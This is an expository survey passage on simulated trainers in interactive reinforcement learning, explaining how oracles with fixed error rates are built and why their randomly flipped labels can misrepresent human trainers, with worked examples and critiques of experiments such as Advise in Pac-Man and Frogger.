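# Simulated Trainers and Human Error in Interactive Reinforcement Learning

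## How agents learn from trainers, and why researchers simulate them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards, without being shown the right answers in advance. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person, the trainer, watches the agent and tells it when it has done well or badly, or suggests what to do next. Researchers hope that a little of this input will spare the agent a lot of trial and error. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lists applications that include teaching robots to dance and building dialogue systems.

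Because human trainers are slow and expensive, many researchers test their methods on a simulated oracle, a program that answers in the trainer's place using a known good policy. Human trainers also make mistakes, which the program imitates by giving wrong answers at random at a fixed rate. If the agent still learns well, the researchers may conclude that the method can cope with unreliable trainers. That conclusion may not hold for people if their errors follow a different pattern.

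### A board of nine squares

In an invented example, an agent starts in the south-west corner of a three-by-three board, and its goal is in the north-east corner. Each square is a state. In each state the agent has four actions (north, east, south, west), and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. The rewards follow the simplest grid-world scheme in Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, which gives −1 for every time step and 1 for reaching the goal. To keep the sums easy, this example assumes that the last move earns 1 instead of −1.

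A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible from then on. The shortest route from the starting corner takes four moves and earns −1 −1 −1 +1 = −2. Such a route can start by going east or north, so both actions have a Q-value of −2. Going south or west hits a wall and uses a move without leaving the corner, so those actions have a Q-value of −3. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value, which here can be either east or north.

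The agent knows none of these numbers when it starts. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action and corrects the entry after every move:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the entry. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and is 1 in this example. It is unrelated to discounting a trainer, which means giving a trainer's input less weight because it seems unreliable. If the table starts with all zeros and α = 0.5, the first move out of the corner changes its entry to −0.5, and the first step onto the goal changes its entry to +0.5. Over many attempts, the goal's effect on the entries spreads back to the corner, roughly one square at a time.

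This is quick on nine squares but soon becomes slow on larger boards. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), ordinary Q-learning needed roughly 30,000 games to settle on a version of Pac-Man with a five-by-five board, two food pellets and one ghost.

A trainer can shorten the wait by saying "right" as soon as the agent steps east out of the corner, long before any reward from the goal has propagated back to that step. The designer must decide how the algorithm uses this feedback, and Yu and colleagues compared four options. Reward shaping turns the label into a number and adds it to the reward, so if "right" is worth 1, the step east earns 0 instead of −1. Q augmentation adds the number to the Q-value. Action biasing adds it only when the agent compares its actions. Control sharing uses a weighted coin toss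 to select the next action from either the trainer's policy or the agent's own.

All of these except control sharing need a rate for converting feedback into reward, and there isn't an obvious one. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed avoiding the conversion in *Policy Shaping*. Policy shaping, as they define it, treats feedback as evidence about which action is best and combines that evidence with the agent's own policy, using an algorithm called Advise. They also found that when feedback was sparse or inconsistent, agents that received it as extra reward could get stuck in endless loops.

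### Feedback and action advice

Feedback is a judgement, such as "right" or "wrong", on an action the agent has already taken. Action advice is a recommendation of what the agent should do next. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, also distinguish the two by timing, with advice coming before the action and feedback after it.

Advice carries more information than criticism. If the agent steps west and the trainer says "wrong", three other directions remain possible, while "go north" leaves only one. The trainer also sees advice take effect at once, because the agent carries it out. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say this is why people find advising less frustrating than criticizing. They cite user experiments by Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh in which advice took less training time than criticism, produced better agents and gave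 people a better experience.

Stored advice converts easily into feedback. For the simulations in *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), Krening and Feigh wrote a dictionary of recommended actions. One agent received the recommendations directly. The program gave a second agent, which learned by policy shaping, a positive label when its action matched the dictionary and a negative label when it didn't. Feedback can't be converted back into advice, at least not on a board with four actions, because a negative label doesn't identify which of the other three the trainer had in mind.

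### How to build a simulated oracle

An oracle needs a stored answer for every state it may have to judge. Griffith and colleagues labeled the best actions by hand for small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a game about crossing a road. For a larger Frogger board, they let a learning algorithm play 50,000 games, repeated this 500 times, and stored the highest-valued action for each of the 33,360 states encountered. Yu and colleagues ran Q-learning to completion and kept the resulting policy. Karalus and Lindner trained a neural network with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, until it solved each task.

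During the experiment, the program compares the agent's action with the stored answer for the current state and labels it "right" if they match and "wrong" if they don't. Two random draws then make the feedback imperfect. The first determines whether the agent receives any feedback, and the second determines whether the program flips the label before sending it.

Two parameters control the simulated trainer's feedback. Likelihood, L, is the probability that the trainer gives feedback at a given step. Consistency, C, is the probability that a piece of feedback agrees with the optimal policy. For example, with L = 0.1 and C = 0.8, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would receive about 100 labels on average, of which about 80 would be correct and 20 flipped. At C = 0.5, the labels carry no information.

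Other papers use the same two parameters under different names and with slightly different definitions. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "accuracy" and "availability", and Karalus and Lindner use "feedback quality" and "feedback frequency". Karalus and Lindner's low-quality oracle gives random feedback, which reduces correctness less than flipping the label would. A random choice between two labels is correct half the time, so an oracle that chooses randomly on 40% of occasions still has a C of 0.8.

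Another, less visible assumption is that each state has only one best action. In the corner of the nine-square board, east and north are equally good, but an oracle that has stored only "east" will mark north wrong every time, even at C = 1. To avoid this problem, Griffith and colleagues changed the task by attaching a small penalty (−10) to all but one of the optimal actions in any state that had several. Without such a change, C measures agreement with one good policy, and a trainer who knows several good policies will look less consistent than she is.

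### Why researchers use them

The first reason to simulate trainers is the time that human training takes. Yu and colleagues ran a study in which ten volunteers each trained the agent five times. Each run took between an hour and an hour and a half, although the volunteers commented on only about 1% of the steps. A run on a larger Pac-Man board took about 11 times as long, which by their figures would mean about 17 hours of a volunteer's time, so they gave up the idea of using volunteers on it. By comparison, Griffith and colleagues averaged 500 runs for each learning curve in their small games.

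Small studies with people also produce weak statistics. Karalus and Lindner used an oracle because, they warn, evaluations with only a few people can give false readings by chance alone. In *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019), four people trained two kinds of agent on three control tasks, with two recorded runs per person in each condition. The learning curves differed somewhat on the two easier tasks, but the researchers did not consider the differences statistically significant.

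An oracle also lets the experimenter control the error rate. Wout and colleagues could set it to 0, 10 or 20% and rerun the same comparison without a trainer getting tired halfway through. People are bad at deliberately making random errors exactly 20% of the time.

Researchers still simulate trainers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) relies on six types of simulated feedback to allow larger environments and reproducible results. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), one simulated person's answer changes with a set probability, and others have more complex faults, such as forgetting the early part of what they watched.

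### Where oracles and people differ

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list the lack of human-like oracles among the field's open problems. They accept that an oracle saves time early in a project and gives some idea of what to expect. But they report that results with oracles can differ from results with people, and they call for more research into which features of human feedback account for the difference. Their survey covers work published between 2010 and 2019, and they cite only two studies for this claim, one by Krening and Feigh and the other by Yu and colleagues.

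The second of these results was unexpected, because agents trained by the oracle did worse in Pac-Man than agents trained by the volunteers, although both followed the same schedule of early advice. Yu and colleagues examined the oracle's feedback and found that it was clearly bad in a number of states. As in the east-or-north problem, the oracle's feedback was based on a single winning policy, so it penalized every departure from that policy, including moves that belonged to other ways of winning.

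Wout and colleagues saw a similar pattern with COACH, an older method in which the trainer tells the agent to increase or decrease an action. In a pole-balancing task, COACH coped poorly with an oracle's errors but did not show this weakness when people trained it. They suggest that people adapt by giving several corrections in a row when they see that one was too weak, which a static oracle never does. That is plausible, but four trainers are too few to establish it. The four may also have made fewer errors than the oracle.

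Huang, Aronson and Short put the complaint more strongly in 2024, writing that perfect oracles give dense feedback without errors or delay, and that algorithms developed on them may behave in unstable or unexpected ways with real people. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on manipulation tasks and took over when they saw fit. They tended to step in when the robot's progress seemed slow, and their corrections were suboptimal. Both findings contradicted assumptions in earlier simulations of such takeovers.

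Adding errors to a perfect oracle answers only part of this criticism, because the pattern of errors also matters. The standard set-up flips each label at random, independently and with the same probability. Griffith and colleagues justify this by assuming that the trainer knows the right answer but communicates it over a noisy channel.

Human errors can differ from this model in four ways. Biased errors are more common in one direction, for instance when a trainer praises bad actions more often than she criticizes good ones. Clustered errors are concentrated in particular states or stretches of time, such as a corner of the board that the trainer has misunderstood. Delay is the time between an action and the feedback meant for it, and an agent that ignores it will apply the feedback to the wrong action. Drift is a change in the trainer's accuracy, standards or amount of feedback over a session.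 A single value of C can describe the average accuracy of any of these trainers, but it can't be used to distinguish between them.

### Three things that might transfer

A claim that a result from simulated trainers "carries over" to people could be about the size of a benefit, the ranking of methods, or the advice on how much to trust a trainer, and one of these can carry over without the others.

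In the Pac-Man experiment by Yu and colleagues, the oracle understated what people could achieve. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), by contrast, agents trained on human ratings performed almost as well as agents trained on simulated ones, even though people often gave different ratings to stretches of behavior that had earned similar rewards. But each rating covered a whole stretch, so delay and confusion over single actions could do less harm.

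In Pac-Man, the oracle's ranking of methods matched the ranking with people better. Action biasing and control sharing beat reward shaping and Q augmentation both with an oracle that commented on every step and was right 55% of the time, and with human trainers. A fifth method, which switches among the other four according to the rewards each has earned, did best in both cases. In the pole-balancing task, the ranking depended on the error rate. Action biasing and control sharing did much worse than the other two when the oracle's answers were close to random, but with people all four methods performed about equally, slightly better than plain Q-learning. So a ranking found with an oracle may hold with people if the experimenter has picked roughly the right C, which is hard to know beforehand.

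Advice about how much an agent should trust its trainers depends most heavily on the random-flip assumption. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), eight simulated trainers had consistencies (C) ranging from 0.2 to 0.9, and an agent that estimated each trainer's C did clearly better than one that assumed 0.8 for everybody. Even a trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the agent knows this and reverses the labels. But this works only because a single number fully describes such a trainer's errors. If a person is reliable on most of the board but very unreliable in one corner, an agent that applies her average C everywhere will trust her too much in that corner and too little elsewhere. Griffith and colleagues conceded that a static model of C might not be enough for real people, and left estimating C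 during training to future work.

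## The policy shaping oracle: a trainer with a fixed error rate

Advise, the policy shaping algorithm that Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, needs one number about the trainer, her consistency C. The agent uses C and the "right" and "wrong" labels it has received to calculate how likely each action is to be the best one. Later researchers adopted the simulated trainer along with the algorithm, so the assumptions behind C affect their work too.

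### From labels to probabilities

Suppose an agent has repeated the same action in the same state and received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, each "right" label had a probability of C and each "wrong" label a probability of 1 − C, so the probability of this sequence of labels is C^r × (1 − C)^w. If the action is not optimal, the two probabilities swap, and the sequence has a probability of (1 − C)^r × C^w.

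Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, combines the two. If the agent starts out treating the action as equally likely to be optimal or not, the rule gives

P(optimal) = C^r (1 − C)^w / [C^r (1 − C)^w + (1 − C)^r C^w]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^w (1 − C)^w leaves only the difference between the two counts, Δ = r − w:

P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.7, a single "right" label makes the probability 0.7, a lead of two "right" labels over "wrong" ones makes it 0.84, and a lead of five makes it 0.99. Only the lead matters, so 12 "right" labels and 10 "wrong" ones give the same probability as 2 "right" labels and no "wrong" ones. At C = 0.5 the probability is always 0.5, and below that each "right" label lowers it and each "wrong" label raises it.

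This version treats each action separately. For their experiments Griffith and colleagues went a step further and assumed that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind for each state. A "right" for one action is then also a "wrong" for all the others, and the weight of action a becomes

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

On the nine-square board, north is the only optimal action in the square directly below the goal. Suppose C = 0.7 and the agent has received two "right" labels for going north and one "wrong" label for going west. North gets a weight of 0.7² × 0.3⁻¹, or about 1.63, and west gets 0.7⁻¹ × 0.3², or about 0.13. East and south, which have no labels, get 0.3 each. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 69% for north, 5% for west and 13% each for east and south.

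### Adding the agent's own experience

The agent also has a policy that it has learned from rewards. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each Q-value. The agent repeatedly draws one value per action from these ranges and records which action has the highest value each time. An action that has the highest value in 40% of many such draws has an estimated 40% chance of being optimal.

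Both policies are now lists of probabilities over the same actions, so Advise multiplies them entry by entry and rescales the result. If the agent is below the goal and early bad luck has led it to favor west, with 40% for west and 20% for each of the others, multiplying by the feedback policy gives about 66% for north, 10% for west and 12% each for east and south. Three labels are enough to overturn this weak preference, but they would hardly change the choices of an agent whose own policy, after thousands of games, gave one action 99.9%.

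One reviewer of the paper objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already account for reliability, because when C is close to 0.5 the feedback policy is nearly flat and multiplying by it barely changes the result. This depends on how accurately each source's uncertainty is estimated. They conceded in the paper that Bayesian Q-learning's estimate is only approximate, and they tuned an extra exploration setting by hand because the algorithm settled on a policy too quickly.

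### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the trainer knows the right answer, that noise flips each label independently with the same probability, and that every label refers to the action the agent has just taken. These assumptions allowed Griffith and colleagues to claim that a trainer who comments at least occasionally, with any C other than 0.5, will eventually provide enough information for the agent to choose the optimal policy with certainty.

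The reviewers questioned several of these assumptions. One described an animal trainer who teaches a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it, deliberately changing her standards. Griffith and colleagues answered that early feedback would still guide the agent's exploration, and that the agent's own learned values should produce the right behavior once feedback declined. But the formula doesn't discount old labels, so praise for approaching the chain stays in Δ until the trainer cancels it with an equal number of "wrong" labels. Until then, the agent has to overcome it with experience from rewards.

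The same reviewer thought the assumption that a person knows only one optimal action was too strong. The reply was that this assumption lets the agent learn more from each label, and that a trainer who praised two good actions would slow the agent down but not mislead it, since it would still rank both above the bad ones.

The reviewer suggested that much human inconsistency comes from people reacting one move too late, and that Advise might cope with this delay because it allows for inconsistency. That was perhaps too generous to the method, because errors caused by delay are not random. If the agent habitually follows a good move with the same bad one, late praise will repeatedly label the bad move as good. Griffith and colleagues left matching labels to actions for future work.

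### Why repetition cures random errors

The most important feature of this oracle is that its errors are independent. The following example is invented, and its figures are ordinary binomial arithmetic. A trainer watches the agent go north from the square below the goal. Her feedback is right 70% of the time, and her mistakes are random and independent of one another.

A single label has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the agent collects five labels and goes with the majority, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. This falls to about 5% with 15 labels and to less than 2% with 25. The agent can reduce the error just by revisiting the square to collect more labels, without knowing why the trainer errs.

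If the trainer comments on one step in ten, collecting 15 labels for one action in one state takes about 150 visits. A less accurate trainer has to give far more labels. At C = 0.55, the majority of 15 labels is wrong about 35% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes roughly 270 labels. If the trainer made the same mistakes on the same squares every time, repeated labels would add no information.

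### The Pac-Man and Frogger experiments

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, played on a five-by-five board, the agent earned 10 points for each of the two food pellets and 500 for clearing both. It lost 1 point per time step and 500 if the ghost caught it. In Frogger, played on a four-by-four board with two cars and two water hazards, the agent earned 500 points for crossing the road and lost 500 for being run over or jumping into the water. The only human judgment in the feedback came from the hand-labeled answers the oracle used.

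They compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in four settings of L and C, averaging 500 runs of 300 games each. The scores below give total reward relative to the maximum possible, with 0 set to the result of an agent that learned from rewards alone. A negative score means the feedback lowered the agent's total reward.

| Setting | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
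|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: L = 1.0, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reduced consistency: L = 1.0, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Reduced frequency: L = 0.1, C = 1.0 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate: L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
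| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the published results, the labels and numbers for the two middle settings don't match. "Reduced consistency" appears above L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, and "reduced frequency" above L = 1.0 and C = 0.55. The table above keeps the labels and swaps the two pairs of numbers, because the paper's discussion puts the worst result under reduced consistency. A separate test at C = 0.55 also supports the swap. It found that action biasing did best in Pac-Man when it ignored the feedback altogether, which would make little sense if feedback at that consistency had helped it.

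Advise had the highest average in six of the eight comparisons, but it came third in the moderate setting in Pac-Man. Its gain over learning from rewards alone was largest when the labels were perfect. When the labels were barely better than chance, Advise did about as well as learning from rewards alone, while control sharing's performance collapsed in Pac-Man.

The set-up favored Advise, which received the true value of C and faced errors from exactly the process its formula assumes. Griffith and colleagues had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings, though they acknowledged that different ones might have worked better in the harder cases. They argued that those settings need retuning for every game and every trainer, whereas C depends only on the trainer. Results on a larger Frogger board supported this argument. With the settings unchanged, the three other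 methods did about as well as no feedback, while Advise still helped.

Every setting had feedback on at least one step in ten. A reviewer had asked for likelihoods below 1%, which would have been closer to how rarely the volunteers gave feedback in the later study by Yu and colleagues. People replaced the simulated trainer in a 2015 follow-up experiment, where they taught a Pac-Man agent. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, credits Advise with beating other methods on synthetic feedback and cites the 2015 experiment as its validation on human trainers.

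### What happens when the agent misjudges C

A real person's C is unknown, so Griffith and colleagues generated feedback with L = 0.5 and a true C of 0.8, and gave the agent an estimated C of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55.

With the low estimate, the agent wasted most of the feedback and learned about as slowly as one without a trainer. Under the formula, an agent that believes C is 0.8 is 98% sure of an action once "right" labels outnumber "wrong" ones by three, but an agent that believes C is 0.55 needs a lead of 21 to be equally sure. The high estimate did better than the correct one in both games, probably because the majority of labels was soon right anyway and the overconfident agent acted on it sooner.

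Griffith and colleagues warned that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is very infrequent. They advised using the closest possible overestimate, wording that one of their reviewers had suggested. Taken literally, an estimate of 1.0 means that a single mistaken "wrong" can reduce a good action's probability to zero. The agent then stops taking the action and never receives the labels that would have corrected the mistake.

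The advice is safer for some trainers than for others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, agents learned Pac-Man from one simulated trainer at a time, with L = 0.2 and a range of true consistencies (C). The researchers describe the impact of fixing the estimate of C at 0.8 as severe when that estimate was wrong. If a trainer's true C is 0.2, an estimate of 0.8 makes the agent believe the opposite of what it should.

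The alternative in that study is to estimate C during training. The agent compares the trainer's labels for an action with its current belief that the action is optimal, which is based on both the labels and the rewards. It keeps a running average of the results over the states it visits. This works only if the rewards are informative enough to check the trainer against, and it still produces one C per trainer. As future work, the researchers suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, so that an agent could detect a trainer who becomes unreliable only in certain situations.

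### Random advice in a Minecraft maze

Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, tried a similar oracle that gave action advice. Their agent had to find an object in a copy of Minecraft from images alone, using a neural network to estimate its Q-values. At each step it could act at random, follow the network or follow the oracle's advice. It asked for less advice as the network's prediction errors shrank. In one version it also relied less on the oracle if the two kept disagreeing.

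With perfect advice, the agent learned the harder of two mazes faster than a similar agent without an oracle. The researchers then lowered the oracle's accuracy. At 50%, when its answers were effectively random, the agent performed about as well as the baseline. They concluded that the method tolerates human error as long as the person is right more than half the time.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A tie at 50% shows that the agent can learn without relying on useless advice, which is valuable. It is weaker evidence about a person who gives good advice nearly everywhere but always gives the same bad advice at one junction, because her good advice elsewhere might lead the agent to trust her there too.

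Lin and colleagues suspected that their oracle was harsher than a person would be. It could repeatedly tell the agent to walk into a wall, which they called "quite antagonistic", and they thought this had lowered the averages. They had no human trainers to compare it with. They are probably right that few people would keep giving that advice. But walking into a wall wastes only one step, while a believable wrong turn into a long dead end wastes many, so errors that look more sensible could do more damage.

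### Who supplied the 40% noise

Li, Das and Taylor (2024) report in *CANDERE-COACH* that an agent can learn when up to 40% of its feedback is wrong, which corresponds to C = 0.6. They motivate the work with human weaknesses such as distraction and limited expertise, but a program supplied the feedback. It compared each action with an expert policy that the researchers had trained beforehand, and flipped each label independently with the same fixed probability.

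Their agent never sees the rewards, so unlike Advise it can't check the trainer against its own results. Instead, a second neural network learns to predict the label for each state and action. If the noise rate is 30%, the agent keeps the 70% of labels that this network predicts best. It also reverses some of the labels that the network predicts worst. For this to work, the researchers tell the agent the noise rate and first train the second network on a small set of correct labels (25 to 40 in the pole-balancing tests).

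They tested the method on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a key to open a door. With 30% noise, it beat Deep COACH, the method it extends, on all three tasks. With 40%, it still had the best average scores, but its pole-balancing was unstable and its landing scores were below the threshold for success. When the initial labels also contained errors, it worked with 10 or 20% noise but began to do poorly at 30%.

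Ordinary Deep COACH, which has no filter, also learned to balance the pole at 40% noise when it had unlimited feedback, although slowly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the law of large numbers, since errors average out over enough labels as long as correct labels outnumber incorrect ones. With limited feedback, the same agent got worse and even lost what it had learned, so the filter's main benefit is that the agent can learn from fewer labels.

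The filter probably also depends on errors being random. It can detect an isolated flipped label because that label conflicts with the labels for similar situations. If a trainer misjudges a whole group of similar situations in the same way, her labels there will agree, and the second network may learn her mistake. Li and colleagues leave situation-dependent errors, errors biased in one direction, and a study with people to future work.

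Papers that cite the result can leave out these limits. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) lists CANDERE-COACH among work on noisy signals "provided by humans or teachers" and describes it as "demonstrating robustness under substantial noise". That description is accurate only for the kind of noise the program produced.

### Random errors in studies from 2025 and 2026

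Researchers still regularly use random flips to simulate a trainer's mistakes. In preference-based reinforcement learning, where the trainer says which of two stretches of behavior is better, they often reverse some of the answers at random. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reverses 10 or 15% of them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) flips 10 or 20% of labels on single stretches of behavior, but adds other faults, such as skipped answers and extra weight on whatever the trainer saw last.

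*Residual Reward Models* also notes that such mistakes, oddly, occur in easy and hard comparisons alike. One would expect a person to err mostly when two options are close. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulates errors this way, but cautions that doing so may underestimate human error because people also misclick. Random flips perhaps imitate misclicks better than they imitate other human mistakes.

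More feedback has repeatedly helped agents overcome this kind of noise. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) trained a simulated walker on comparisons from two reliable experts and three who answered at random. The walker performed well below its ceiling with 500 to 1,000 comparisons, but it performed well with 3,000 to 5,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaced a fixed share of the ratings with random ones and found that larger shares slowed learning more.

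For action advice, the result depends on what the simulated trainer does when it is wrong. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, gave simulated trainers a fixed availability and accuracy, much like L and C, on a grid where the goal moved every ten episodes. Wrong advice was always the worst available action, and the agent followed all advice. It reached the goal in 52% of episodes when availability and accuracy were both 0.6, and in 18% when both were 0.2, the same as with no trainer. Mesto and Cruz describe 0.6 as a critical threshold for each, but they tested only steps of 0.2, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It is also specific to this setup, where the errors were unusually harmful and the agent was unusual in never ignoring advice. Lin and colleagues' agent could ignore its oracle, and it did no worse than its baseline at an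 accuracy of 0.5.

A method can also turn independent errors into dependent ones. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) uses a simulated trainer that advises on half of the steps and is right either always or 90% of the time. The agent stores each piece of advice and reuses it in similar states, on average more than 100,000 times per experiment in one walking task. In that task, the method remained sensitive to the 10% of bad advice, as the older methods were. Liang and Cruz explain that it retrieves advice without judging its quality. A random error by the trainer can therefore recur in many related states, although the agent combines up to five stored memories at a time, which should cancel some of the mistakes.

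Other researchers have started to move away from uniform errors. *COLLIE* (2026) uses random labels only in a band around the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where a person might hesitate. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier noise-robust methods perform well when labels flip with a fixed probability, and tests errors that depend on what the trainer is looking at.

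## Pac-Man players who taught better than the oracle

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested Advise with people instead of a simulated trainer. The team, which included Charles Isbell and Andrea Thomaz, two of the researchers who had developed Advise, recruited 26 volunteers to judge Pac-Man's moves. The volunteers turned out to be better trainers than an oracle, although the team had expected them to be useful but not as good.

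### The same moves for every trainer

Live training makes trainers hard to compare. An agent that learns from a good trainer soon reaches different parts of the game, so two people judge different moves. Cederborg and colleagues avoided this by having every trainer judge the same five-minute videos move by move. They recorded the videos in advance by playing Pac-Man themselves, winning some games and losing others.

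The volunteers first played the game for five minutes and judged a practice video. They then judged one video on each of two test boards, board 2 and board 3. One key meant "correct action" and another meant "bad action", and Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time to answer. The researchers call these instructions open-ended because they didn't tell the volunteers what pressing neither key would mean.

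To build the oracle, the researchers ran Q-learning until it produced a policy that always won. The oracle labeled a recorded move "right" if it matched this policy and "wrong" if it didn't. It gave no feedback on a move that Q-learning had never tried in that state.

Each set of labels then went to new agents, which played 1,000 games each. They learned from rewards by Q-learning and used the Advise formula to combine their own policy with the labels, with C fixed at 0.7 for both the people and the oracle. In this simpler version of the formula, praise for one move does not count against the others. Because Q-learning eventually finds an optimal policy on these boards even without a trainer, the researchers compared average scores over the 1,000 games, which are higher when an agent learns faster.

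| Source of labels | Learning runs | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 100 | 426 ± 2.3 | 354 ± 7.2 |
| Oracle | 100 | 444 ± 2.0 | 372 ± 5.3 |
| 26 people, open-ended instructions | 780 | 462 ± 1.1 | 413 ± 4.0 |
| 13 people, told that silence means "good" | 390 | 447 ± 1.8 | 371 ± 5.3 |
| 13 people, told that silence means "bad" | 390 | 459 ± 1.8 | 410 ± 5.6 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. The oracle's labels raised the average score by 18 points on each board. Labels from people given open-ended instructions raised it by 36 points on board 2 and 59 on board 3.

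### Only one way to win

The researchers examined the oracle's labels and found clearly bad feedback in a number of states. The oracle had stored one winning policy and marked every departure from it as wrong, even when the move was part of another winning strategy. A person could approve of several good strategies. The oracle was reliable where only one move made sense, such as when Pac-Man had a single escape from a ghost, which is probably why its labels still helped.

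An invented example on the nine-square board shows how much damage such labels can do. Suppose north and east are both good moves out of the starting corner, but the oracle has stored only "east", and a video shows someone leaving the corner by going north three times. With C = 0.7, the three "wrong" labels lower the probability that north is a good move from 50% to about 7%. The other three moves don't appear in the video, so they stay at 50%. An agent with no preference of its own will then go north about 5% of the time and in each of the other directions about 32% of the time. Its chance of making a good move out of the corner is about 36%, compared with 50% without a trainer and about 59% if a person had approved of north three times.

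The recordings probably worsened the oracle's weakness. The oracle could reject a good move, but it could recommend its stored move only if the video also showed it. In live training, the agent would eventually try going east, and the oracle would praise it.

Repetition can't correct these errors, because the oracle will reject the same good move every time the agent makes it. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may also repeat their errors, because someone who has misjudged a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

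The problem can arise whenever an oracle relies on one stored answer to a task that, unlike the adjusted games of Griffith and colleagues, has several good ones. Researchers still build oracles from a single solution. *CueLearner* (2025) took most of its feedback from one trained agent in a billiards task and from a route planner in a navigation task. The researchers considered it impractical to use people for so many runs, and used human feedback only in a final navigation experiment.

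### How firm the result is

The published confidence intervals are too narrow for a claim about people. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of the 26 volunteers' labels and counted all 780 results as independent samples, although agents trained on the same person's labels are evidence about only one person. In the worst case, all the spread in the scores came from differences between volunteers. With standard deviations of 15.4 points on board 2 and 56.9 on board 3, the intervals would then be about ±5.9 and ±21.9 points. The gaps of 18 and 41 points between people and the oracle would still be larger than these intervals.

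The average volunteer's lead looks real, but some volunteers probably taught worse than the oracle. On board 3, the scores of agents trained on the oracle's labels had a standard deviation of 27 points, just from chance during learning. If chance contributed as much with human labels, differences between the volunteers had a standard deviation of about 50 points, more than their average lead. Assuming a bell curve, this rough estimate implies that about one in five volunteers did worse than the oracle on this board.

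A more serious limitation is that the experiment sampled 26 people but only one oracle. The oracle's interval measures how much 100 agents varied when they learned from the same labels, not how an oracle with another winning policy would have scored. If Q-learning had happened to learn a policy closer to how the experimenters played in the videos, the oracle would have rejected fewer good moves.

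The explanation is also less certain than the result. Cederborg and colleagues offer it as a possibility, based on inspecting the labels. They could have tested it by adding a second oracle that accepted every winning move. If that oracle had taught as well as the volunteers, the first oracle's reliance on a single policy would clearly have been the cause.

The conditions suited people, too. The game paused after each move, so a slow reaction didn't attach a label to the wrong move. The videos didn't respond to feedback, so the volunteers weren't watching an agent improve, which might have led them to change their standards. They had also just played the game themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how well people judge single moves, but it provides little evidence about the delay and drift that come with live training.

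The researchers also did not measure how often the volunteers were right, so C = 0.7 was an assumption, and perhaps a pessimistic one. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) could check labels directly because their task had known correct answers. A virtual dog had to run towards whichever edge of the screen a rat was coming from. About 8.5% of their volunteers' labels were wrong, which corresponds to a C of about 0.92. In a study with paid online workers, some of whom trained a robot instead of a dog, the figure was 3.4%, or a C of about 0.97. Pac-Man is harder to judge, so its trainers may well have been less accurate.

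It isn't clear who would have gained from a higher setting of C, which would have given more weight to the oracle's good labels near ghosts but also to its rejections of other winning moves. Cederborg and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's assumptions about people are reasonable. The scores don't quite establish this, because labels can speed up learning even if C is wrong and the errors are not independent.

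### When the trainer says nothing

On average, the volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of the moves. The standard oracle's silences are random, so the agent can safely ignore them. But a person may be silent because the move was acceptable, because it was bad but not worth a comment, or because she was unsure.

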